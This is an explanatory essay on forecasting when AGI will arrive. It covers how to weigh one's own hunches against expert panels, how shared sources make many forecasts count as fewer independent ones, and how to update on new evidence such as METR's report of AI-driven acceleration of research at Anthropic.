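Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured how far people move towards advice, using a task much like forecasting a date. He asked 30 students for the years of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again with another student's answer and could revise their own. They earned a small bonus for every answer that was more accurate than average. On average they moved only 27% of the way towards the advice, although the advisers were about as accurate as they were. Yaniv calculated that moving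 44% of the way would have been best.

The advice still reduced the students' average error from 56 years to 45. Giving it 17 percentage points more weight on every question would have made their errors only 3% to 6% smaller, a gain that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all, so the forecaster needn't worry much about whether to give her impression 10% or 15% weight.

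The less knowledgeable students gave the advice a weight of 33%, compared with 20% for the more knowledgeable ones. In a second experiment, the less knowledgeable students cut their errors by 27% and the others by 6%. The more knowledgeable students also gave advice less weight the further it was from their own answer. A forecaster whose own estimate is 60% may likewise be tempted to dismiss a panel's estimate of 20% because the gap is so large.

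In Yaniv's third experiment, the computer generated advice by adding a number of years to each student's own answer or subtracting it. This advice contained no information, and following it barely improved accuracy. Moving an estimate towards another number helps only if that number reflects somebody's knowledge.

Averaging would have helped much more when people had several opinions to use. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group gave their own estimates, then saw five by other people and could revise their own. The other group saw six estimates by other people but not the name of the food, so they could not form their own opinion.

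| Estimate | Average error in calories |
|---|---|
| Own first estimate | 91 |
| Own estimate, revised after seeing five others | 76 |
| Estimate by people who didn't know which food it was | 66 |
| Simple average of the six estimates | 55 |

The students who knew the food were more confident than those who didn't, but less accurate. They kept their original answer more than half the time, and with six opinions available, they were about as accurate as an average of two. A person with no opinion about AI who copies a panel's forecast may likewise feel less sure than a friend with a strong hunch and still be in a better position.

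Reading more opinions doesn't solve the problem by itself. Participants in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones. Yet Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite earlier work in which people gave roughly the same total weight to other people's opinions whether there were two, four or eight of them. Someone who treats the LEAP panel as a single opinion makes the same mistake.

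One way to avoid it is to treat one's own estimate as if it were a stranger's. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, even though both tasks gave them the same feedback about past accuracy. The forecaster can write down her 60%, choose a weight before she looks at the panel's number, and do the calculation on paper.

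These experiments compared students with other students, whereas the forecaster is less expert than the panel. If she gave the panel the weight that Yaniv's students gave each other, she would move only from 60% to 49%. Even the best weight in his experiment would leave her at 42%, which is far too high if the panel knows much more than she does. In a model by the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, whether averaging beats choosing the better judge depends on how much the two judges differ in ability, how likely a person is to notice the difference, and how much the judges' information overlaps. A large and obvious difference in ability favours choosing the better judge, and the difference between a panel of specialists and someone without a model of AI is usually large and obvious.

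Agreement also carries a risk. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that advice matching a person's opinion can make an overconfident person even more overconfident. Greater confidence was justified for the doctors with separate calculations, but it isn't for two readers of the same newspaper who both say 60%.

People may also be too quick to abandon a good adviser. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. The LEAP experts badly misjudged how soon AI would master very hard mathematics, and a reader who remembers only that may give their other forecasts too little weight.

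### A rule for intuitions that start weak

The forecaster should at first give her own impression no weight. She has no track record of predicting anything about AI and can't name evidence that the panel lacked, so her answer is the panel's 20%. Her view should start to count once she has a track record or new evidence.

To build a record, she can choose questions about AI that will resolve within a year or two and for which a panel has published a median forecast. She writes down her own estimate for each question before looking at the panel's. When the answer arrives, she notes whether it fell on her side of the panel's median. If she adds nothing to what the panel knows, that will happen about half the time. If it happens 70% of the time, doubling that rate and subtracting 1 gives a weight of 0.4, as it did for the editor with his pairs of manuscripts.

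A short forecasting record is weak evidence of skill, since someone guessing on yes-or-no questions would get seven or more out of ten right about one time in six. A forecaster can allow for this by adding 20 imaginary questions to her record, ten of them answered correctly, much like Tom Davidson's virtual successes.

| Questions resolved | On her side of the panel's median | Weight for her impression | AGI by 2039 |
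|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 20% |
| 10 | 7 | 0.13 | 25% |
| 40 | 28 | 0.27 | 31% |
| 100 | 70 | 0.33 | 33% |

(The last column assumes that her impression stays at 60% and the panel's forecast at 20%.)

The number 20 is a matter of judgement, and a more sceptical person could use 50. She should treat these weights as upper limits, because accuracy about next year's AI has so far been a poor guide to who is right about AGI. Her record also needs to include some questions on which she expected slower progress than the panel did. If the panel has consistently underestimated progress, anyone who always predicts faster progress will build up a good record without knowing much.

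She should use a likelihood ratio instead to account for new evidence that she can describe. Suppose she learns something relevant that the panel could not have known, and judges it 1.5 times as probable if AGI is coming by 2039 as if it isn't. She multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability from 20% to 27%. If she also averages in her impression, it must be the one she had before she learned this, or she will count the same fact twice.

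In December 2026 she can explain very few of her hunches, so she leaves the prior at 20% and saves a dated note with her own estimate of 60%, what she would have said a year earlier, and what changed her mind. As she learns more about AI, she will be able to explain more of her hunches and express more of her judgement as likelihood ratios that other people can check.

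## When many opinions share one source

Counting the same evidence twice makes a forecaster overconfident. Her own impression may rest on facts that the experts behind her adopted forecast had already considered. She may also take agreement among several forecasts as confirmation when they are all based on the same report.

### Evidence the forecast already contains

Suppose the forecaster in the running example decides that what she saw of AI agents this autumn is three times as probable if AGI is coming by 2039 as if it isn't. (The ratio is invented.) Multiplying the panel's odds of 0.25 by 3 gives 0.75, which raises her probability from 20% to about 43%. But some of what impressed her was already public when the LEAP survey closed on 11 May. METR, for instance, had just reported that AI could complete software tasks that take a person about three hours. If the panel's 20% already includes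 half the weight of her evidence, she should multiply by the square root of 3 instead. That gives odds of 0.25 × 1.73 = 0.43, or a probability of about 30%.

Halving the weight means taking a square root because likelihood ratios multiply. If two independent pieces of evidence are equally strong and have a combined ratio of 3, each must have a ratio of √3. More generally, if s is the share of the weight that the forecast already includes:

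new odds = adopted odds × (likelihood ratio)^(1 − s)

| Share already in the forecast | Remaining likelihood ratio | AGI by 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 43% |
| A quarter | 2.3 | 36% |
| Half | 1.7 | 30% |
| Three quarters | 1.3 | 25% |
| All | 1 | 20% |

Engineers have the same problem when they merge position estimates from separate tracking systems. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) explains that multiplying the estimates counts shared information twice and gives an overconfident result. The exact remedy is to divide once by the shared information, as the forecaster divides 3 by √3. But the tracking systems would have to send much more data for an exact calculation, so engineers often approximate. The forecaster has to approximate too, since no panel can list every fact its members considered.

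Dates make it easier to guess the overlap. She can write down what changed her mind, cross out everything that was public before 11 May, and estimate a likelihood ratio for the rest. She will sometimes cross out too much, because an expert who answered in April or in a hurry may have missed something. But she can't tell what the experts missed, and her prior already includes a small correction for their tendency to expect slow progress.

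Some of the overlap may reach her through other people. A colleague who says AGI is ten years away may give technical reasons, and she may think she is weighing those reasons when she is actually trusting the colleague. One reader of *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* thought this was very common. He added that an argument is usually heavily filtered before anyone hears it, so the counterarguments may have been lost. If the colleague got the argument from a LEAP panelist, the panel's forecast probably reflects it already.

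### What ten forecasts are worth

Ten forecasts that agree are worth less than they seem if their authors tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Let σ² be the average squared error of one forecaster. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, show that the average of all n forecasts has an expected squared error of:

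(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors were independent, r would be zero and m forecasters would have an expected squared error of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasters with a correlation (r) of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones (10/8.2). Adding more forecasters hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

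| Number of forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call this result surprising because another expert whose opinions are correlated with the others' usually adds very little information.

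A correlation of 0.8 is realistic for economists. Diebold and colleagues studied forecasts from 1968 to 2023 in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which now has about 40 participants, and found that the correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Ten forecasters were therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones on growth and about 1.5 on inflation, and a group of five to ten captured most of the benefit of averaging. Diebold and colleagues also prove that the formula works for forecasters of unequal accuracy if σ² and r are suitable averages over the whole group.

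Nobody can measure r for the date of AGI, because there are no past arrivals to check forecasts against. The forecasting record suggests that r is high. Superforecasters, AI researchers and LEAP experts mostly erred in the same direction about AI progress in 2025 and 2026. If their errors were independent, roughly as many forecasters would have overestimated progress as underestimated it.

Multiplying odds is especially risky when opinions overlap. Suppose a forecaster and three friends all start at 20% for AGI by 2039, and each friend moves to 40%, which implies evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.7. If the forecaster multiplies her odds by all three ratios, she ends at 83%. If the friends had all read the same essay, the right answer would be 40%. If their opinions have a correlation of 0.8, the three count as 1.15 independent opinions, so she can raise 2.7 to the power of 1.15, which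 gives 44%. Averaging the friends' probabilities gives 40% whatever they had read, so it is safer when she doesn't know how much their evidence overlaps.

Forecasts become more correlated when forecasters can see each other's answers. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites experiments in which this made the crowd less accurate. Da and Huang (2020) found a similar effect on Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. Users who looked at more public information gave less weight to what they knew privately. Their own forecasts improved, but the group's consensus became less accurate because it reflected less of that private knowledge. Estimize later stopped showing users other people's forecasts before they made their own.

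At a correlation of 0.5, all 339 members of the LEAP panel would be worth just under two independent experts. The panel's median is still a better choice than one member's opinion, since a typical member would do worse, but the panel's size doesn't justify much extra confidence in its dates. The superforecasters' headline median of 2047 doesn't add much confidence to the experts' 2050 either, because both groups answered the same question using much the same public evidence.

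### Whom forum users deferred to

Sam Clarke suspected in October 2022 that people interested in AI safety were treating each other's timelines as independent when they all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". People who kept hearing the same view would then be too confident in it, and might conclude that the question was largely settled. Groups of friends could converge on a date without any good reason. People who never discussed whom they trusted would have no chance to notice that they had chosen badly.

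A reader of Clarke's post described an example from 2018. More than a dozen people had told him that AI would soon pass a certain threshold, and when he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. He spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The dozen opinions were worth little more than one. AI did pass the threshold about a year later, so a shared source may be excellent even though the agreement it produces is uninformative.

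*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey of 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Anyone could take part. Respondents ranked the three people or sources they deferred to most on AI timelines, and could name themselves if they relied on their own impression.

Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano formed a middle group, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below that group. Clarke also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

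In Clarke's grouping, the five people most often named represent about three separate lines of thought. Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report into one cluster, named after Open Philanthropy, because their views depended on similar assumptions and arguments. Yudkowsky and his institute formed a second cluster, and Kokotajlo formed a third by himself.

The survey gives some support to Clarke's worry but can't confirm it. The 91 volunteers probably weren't typical even of forum users, and they didn't say how much weight they gave to each name. More people named themselves than Clarke had expected. One commenter suggested that people like to think they have views of their own, so the results might show only whom they claim to defer to. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much checking makes a borrowed view independent. Clarke also suspected hidden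 deference, because some of the less popular names probably relied on the popular ones. The survey is now four years old, and several of the people it covers have changed their forecasts.

### Summaries built on the same reports

A reader who wants to avoid relying on one person may turn to a summary of many forecasts. Karnofsky published an influential summary, *AI Timelines*, in 2021. His estimate drew on nine in-depth pieces and included a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060. He disclosed that many of the pieces came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to lead, and he agreed with sceptics that the whole discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. But he thought it would be a mistake to wait for a mature field of experts to form, because transformative AI might arrive first. He also thought publicising the claim was a good way to find someone who could refute it.

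In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022), Simon and Vasco tried to rebuild Karnofsky's estimate. They counted six of the nine pieces behind it as Open Philanthropy's own. Only three of the nine gave probabilities by date, so they fitted a curve to each and combined the curves.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 25% | 41% | 69% | 30% |
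| Biological anchors | 18% | 40% | 80% | 65% |
| Tom Davidson's base rates | 8% | 11% | 18% | 5% |
| Weighted average of the three | 19% | 39% | 74% | |
| Combined as if independent | 8% | 27% | 77% | |
| Karnofsky's estimate | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% | |

Simon and Vasco judged his estimate reasonable, but asked him to explain how he got it from his sources and how much weight he gave each one. Their own weights show why this matters. They gave more weight to narrower curves, so biological anchors got 65%, but Cotra's curve was narrow partly because it left out her uncertainty about growth rates. The fifth row uses a formula that is correct only if the three sources have independent errors. It puts 69% on 2036 to 2100, compared with 55% for the weighted average. That extra confidence isn't justified, because Davidson took some of his inputs from Cotra.

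Epoch AI published a broader review of ten forecasts, most from 2022 or earlier. Eight staff members rated how much they trusted each forecast, and Epoch AI used the average ratings as weights. It kept the outputs of explicit models separate from forecasts based on people's overall judgement.

| Forecast | By 2050 | Median | Weight in its group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Biological anchors | 47% | 2052 | 50% |
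| Davidson's base rates | 11% | after 2100 | 28% |
| Three other models | 8% to 25% | 2064 or later | 22% |
| Weighted average | 27% | 2089 | |
| **Judgements** | | | |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 60% | 2043 | 40% |
| Metaculus | 63% | 2039 | 23% |
| Cotra's 2022 revision | 60% | 2040 | 17% |
| Karnofsky | 44% | 2060 | 12% |
| 2022 survey of AI researchers | 40% | 2059 | 8% |
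| Weighted average | 57% | 2045 | |

Cotra's model influences at least three of the ten forecasts, so they are a narrower base than their number suggests. Her 2022 revision used the same model as her original report, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the review. Staff who gave more weight to biological anchors also tended to give more weight to Cotra's personal forecast. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus, so those two sources overlap as well.

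The overlap matters much more for the models than for the judgements. Without the biological anchors report, the models' average chance by 2050 falls from 27% to about 11%, so most of it came from that one report. Leaving both Cotra and Karnofsky out of the judgements raises their average only from 57% to 59%, because the other forecasters happened to hold similar views. Even so, a reader who saw five similar forecasts would be wrong to conclude that five people had reached the answer independently.

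It would also be a mistake to average the two groups' medians of 2089 and 2045. Epoch AI notes that people making an overall judgement may already have taken the models into account. Averaging the two would probably count the models twice.

Sharing a source also spreads its errors. Everyone who relied on Cotra's report, including Karnofsky and the readers who trusted his summary, inherited its underestimate of algorithmic progress. Rohin Shah, who adopted the forecast in 2020, had also reviewed the report, so his check was careful but not an independent estimate. A reader who counted all these people as independent sources for a date around 2050 would have been very confident in that date based largely on one report.

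### Reporting an impression and its source

MichaelA (2021), in *Independent impressions*, recommends that people always say whether they are reporting an independent impression or an all-things-considered view. He wants them to feel free to report an impression even when experts disagree with it. This is meant to prevent information cascades, in which people copy earlier opinions and later listeners mistake the copies for new evidence.

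Clarke advises people who don't have time to form their own view to name the person they defer to and explain how they use that person's forecast. For example, someone might say they spent half an hour choosing their own numbers for Cotra's spreadsheet, got 2030, and don't know whether they believe the report's assumptions. A listener then knows to count the 2030 date mostly as Cotra's opinion. Clarke also suggests asking other people how they arrived at their dates.

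These habits have drawbacks. MichaelA himself thinks it would be very inefficient for everyone to form a well-informed impression of every important question. Several readers of both posts doubted that people can keep the two views separate for long, since what they hear from others gradually shapes what seems plausible to them. Admitting that one defers to others can also be embarrassing, and Clarke's readers reported that many people don't answer when asked whose view they are repeating.

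The best approach for a group may also be worse for its individual members. One of MichaelA's readers argued that people whose main contribution is sharing opinions should partly ignore what others believe, even though this makes their own beliefs less useful for decisions. The Estimize results support this view, since users who saw less public information were less accurate themselves but improved the consensus. Another reader went further and wanted people to choose their careers by their independent impressions, so that a community would spread its efforts across many possibilities. MichaelA replied that people differ in what they are good at, and that a community can spread its efforts deliberately without everyone acting on their independent impressions.

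Someone without a model of AI can easily name a source but will struggle to form a worthwhile impression of her own. If the forecaster told her friends only that her median for AGI is 2057, they might count it as one more independent opinion. She should tell them that she calculated the date from the LEAP experts' survey of spring 2026, whose headline median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and that she has added no evidence of her own. If she also mentions her own 60% by 2039, she should explain that it comes from a few months of working with AI agents, and perhaps from newspaper articles whose sources she never checked.

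## Revising the prior as evidence arrives

The forecaster's 20% for AGI by 2039 comes from a survey that closed on 11 May 2026, and she will eventually have to revise it. If time passes without AGI, she should rescale her curve. If news about AI progress appears, she should multiply her odds by a likelihood ratio. When the panel answers the question again, she should replace the old curve with the new one. People who confuse these operations usually count something twice.

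### When AGI has not arrived

Suppose she opens her table again in 2031 and AGI has not arrived. She had put 8% on arrival by then, and that 8% is now ruled out. The other 92% has to add up to 100% again, so she divides what remains by 0.92. Her chance of AGI by 2039 becomes:

(20% − 8%) / (100% − 8%) = 13%

| AGI by | Prior in 2026 | If it has not arrived by 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 15% | 8% |
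| 2039 | 20% | 13% |
| 2050 | 40% | 35% |
| 2065 | 60% | 57% |
| 2100 | 80% | 78% |
| Later or never | 20% | 22% |

Her median moves from 2057 to about 2060. The likelihood ratio gives the same probability of AGI by 2039. If AGI arrives by 2039, the chance that it would not have arrived by 2031 was 12/20, or 60%. If it arrives later, the chance was 100%. The ratio is therefore 0.6, which lowers her odds of AGI by 2039 from 0.25 to 0.15, a probability of 13%.

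This calculation doesn't change her opinion of how AI is developing. Her original curve already implied a hazard rate of about 1.7% for 2032, meaning a 1.7% chance that AGI arrives that year if it hasn't arrived before, and that rate is the same when 2032 begins. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, her chance of AGI by 2039 falls only from 20% to 19%.

Quiet years have a much larger effect on an early forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo's curve, from the opening section, has a median of 2030. If his milestone has not arrived by the end of that year, the same calculation moves his median to about 2036. Quiet years also help a reader decide between forecasters. Kokotajlo's curve gives a 50% chance of no arrival by the end of 2030, and the forecaster's gives 94%, though their milestones differ slightly. If neither has arrived by then, the likelihood ratio is about 1.9 in favour of her curve, and a reader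 who had trusted the two equally should give hers 65% of the weight and his 35%.

Rescaling is enough only if everything else has gone as the panel expected. By 2031 there will be five years of other evidence about AI, and some of it may point to an earlier date.

### Deciding whether evidence is new

The forecaster already leaves out anything that was public before the survey closed. Later news matters only if it differs from what the panel expected. The median LEAP expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. If the record stood at 3.4 hours in December 2026, the forecaster would have learned almost nothing. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert also gave an even chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. A record of eight hours in early 2027 would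 be significant evidence for someone who had adopted either forecast.

Whether a fact is new also depends on the date of the forecast the reader has adopted. In November, METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic had already published an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model, and one of about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. All of this is new to someone relying on a survey from May. Someone using a forecast from late October should count only the difference between METR's findings and Anthropic's estimates, and the fact that outsiders had now checked the data.

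### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They measured progress with Anthropic's own index, which combines scores from many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was about 2, but it thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

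METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that number. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, because people put little effort into them and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

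Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

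Readers can't check much of this evidence. In the opening note to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

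### Estimating a likelihood ratio from rival predictions

To turn such a report into a likelihood ratio, the forecaster needs to know who expected it, because people with longer timelines often expect impressive AI too. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, forecast that events would clearly refute Anthropic's prediction by mid-2027. But it also forecast that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering at leading companies about twice as fast, and would usually succeed at tasks that take an engineer a full day. News that engineers work twice as fast therefore does little to distinguish long timelines from short ones.

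A doubling of overall progress is different, because engineering is only one part of AI research. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Even *AI 2027* had predicted that this much AI-driven acceleration would come about five months later than METR found it.

Evidence can be strong even when it surprises everyone, because a likelihood ratio compares two probabilities and both may be small. If people who expect AGI by 2031 gave METR's result a 4% chance and people who expect it after 2039 gave it 1%, the ratio is 4.

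However, the forecaster is estimating the date of AGI, and METR studied only AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people with long timelines mostly doubt a later step. They think AI could become superhuman at AI research and still lack the data it needs to match experts in other fields. METR's report contains no evidence about that step. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but became less comfortable with them after two weeks of reflection and new evidence.

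She should also look for evidence that points to a later date. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in those companies' real work are far shorter than benchmark results suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released comparable figures. Naam and METR could both be right, since METR measured progress on well-specified tests and Naam looked at messier work.

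The forecaster now has to choose numbers. Suppose she thinks METR's report was three times as probable if AGI arrives by 2031, and one and a half times as probable if it arrives from 2032 to 2039, as it was if AGI comes later or never. For the data on internal work, she chooses 0.6 and 0.8. (All four numbers are invented.)

| AGI arrives | Prior | METR's report | Internal work data | Product | Rescaled |
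|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2031 | 8 | 3 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 13% |
| 2032 to 2039 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 14.4 | 13% |
| Later or never | 80 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 74% |

Her chance of AGI by 2039 rises from 20% to 26%, and her median moves from 2057 to about 2054. If she had read only about METR, that chance would have risen to 34%. Because she divides the future into three periods, she can apply most of the change to the next few years, where the two findings bear most directly on the date.

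Someone who finds such ratios hard to judge can instead compare actual progress with a dated scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They calculated that at this pace the scenario's central event, AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking all of 2027. They expected some further delay because growth in computing power and staff would slow. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Readers can follow this measure without any technical knowledge, but it describes progress relative to one scenario, whose account of the later steps could still be wrong.

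### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times in a year and explained each change. It uses three milestones that are easy to confuse. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which makes it the closest of the three to AGI.

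| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

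Kokotajlo's forecast was 2027 in both August and November, but the August date was for automated coding and the November date was for a harder milestone that he had previously expected to arrive about a year later. Someone who remembered only the year might think his forecast hadn't changed. The group's 35% to 65% chance of arrival before 2028 was for a third milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

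The sequence began with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. It attributed the change mainly to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Eleven months later, METR's report suggested that this speed-up was already large.

一色 (2026), the editor of a Japanese technology site, reported the model's central dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Two of the model's authors had different medians for the Automated Coder: Kokotajlo's was more than a year earlier, and Lifland's was later. 一色 also attributed the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips, which is not the reason the group emphasised. Anyone copying a forecast should therefore check its authors' explanation and note whether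 the forecast is the model's or an individual author's.

By April, both men had shortened their median timelines for the Automated Coder by about a year and a half. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons. METR had revised its time horizon measurements, and new models continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo now thought the horizon doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5. A reader who followed METR's published charts could have made a similar adjustment. But Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, which a reader could not have worked out from the charts.

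The August update changed the method more than the dates. The group added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and found that these roughly agreed with the estimate from time horizons. It also clarified that its forecasts assume companies go as fast as technically feasible. This matters to anyone who copied the April dates believing they already allowed for a slowdown.

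Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder had an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070. His median for the Superhuman AI Researcher then moved about three years in three months. That is a large change, but the wide interval shows he had never been confident in a date near 2030.

### Filtering the model's runs

The AI Futures Model simulates many futures. Each run uses different values for the uncertain inputs and produces its own dates. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues kept the model unchanged but discarded the runs that didn't match the new evidence.

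The forecasters first had to convert METR's estimate into the speedup due to AI, which the model calculates. They settled on a factor of 1.7, and a rough calculation gives the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The forecasters then kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

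This result depends on how the runs reach 1.7. Many get there because AI's contribution is growing extremely fast, and it keeps growing just as fast afterwards. When the group also required the runs to match a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the steepest runs dropped out and the date moved later.

Simpler methods gave somewhat later dates than the filtered model.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
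|---|---|
| Model runs that match 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

These methods all use data from Anthropic or METR's study of it, so their agreement adds less support than agreement among four separate studies would. Overall, the group forecast that the milestone would probably arrive during 2027, but it did not commit to February.

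### When to condition a model and when to doubt it

In August, such a fast acceleration had less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of the model. Filtering the runs assumes that the model was right and that events followed one of its rarer paths. If the model is wrong, the surviving runs may match November for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to 2027.

Bayes' rule covers both possibilities. Suppose a reader is 80% confident in the model, which gave the outcome 4%. She puts the remaining 20% on something being wrong with the model or with METR's measurement, and thinks that in that case a result like this had a 20% chance. (Apart from the 4%, these numbers are invented.) The model's share is now:

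(0.8 × 4%) / (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20%) = 44%

Her confidence in the model has fallen from 80% to 44%, so she should give the filtered date less than half the weight. A surprising outcome is a reason to doubt a model only if some other explanation made that outcome more likely. If the alternative had also given the outcome only 4%, her confidence would have stayed at 80%.

METR's result has at least three other possible explanations. Tadepalli thinks that growth in the computing power that companies use for experiments, as opposed to training, probably drove much of the acceleration. The period METR used for comparison may have been unusually slow, and the index may overstate how much the newest models have improved. The AI Futures Project looked for the causes of its error and suggested several changes to the model, but reached no firm conclusion.

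The filtered date of February 2027 also assumes that the factor of 1.7 is correct, although METR's range was wide. At the low end of that range, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. If eight times as many of the model's runs had a factor near 1.2 as near 1.7, and METR was four times as likely to report what it did if the true factor was 1.7, the slower runs would still be twice as probable as the faster ones. Weighting every run by how well it fits METR's evidence, instead of keeping only the closest matches, would therefore probably give a later date.

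Conditioning makes sense when the measurement is precise and the surviving runs also fit facts that nobody used to select them. The filtered runs can be tested against at least one such fact. In the typical filtered run, AI was already about as good as a median researcher at choosing what to investigate by September 2026. Someone inside a leading company could judge whether that was true, but a reader without a model of AI can't, so she should treat the filtered date as one possibility and keep a substantial part of her earlier, wider forecast.

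### Why forecasts should not drift predictably

If the forecaster were sure that her chance of AGI by 2039 would be 30% next year, she should already believe 30%. More generally, the probability she holds today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose she thinks there is a one in four chance of news that would raise her 20% to 35%. Then the absence of that news has to lower it to 15%:

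1/4 × 35% + 3/4 × 15% = 20%

The rule allows her forecast to move in the same direction most of the time. Each year without AGI or other news slightly lowers her probability of AGI by 2039. She can predict this and still be rational, because there is a small chance that AGI arrives and the probability jumps to 100%. For 2027, a 1.5% chance of rising to 100% and a 98.5% chance of falling to just under 19% average out to 20%. The rule applies to probabilities and not to medians, and her median will move later in any year without AGI or other news.

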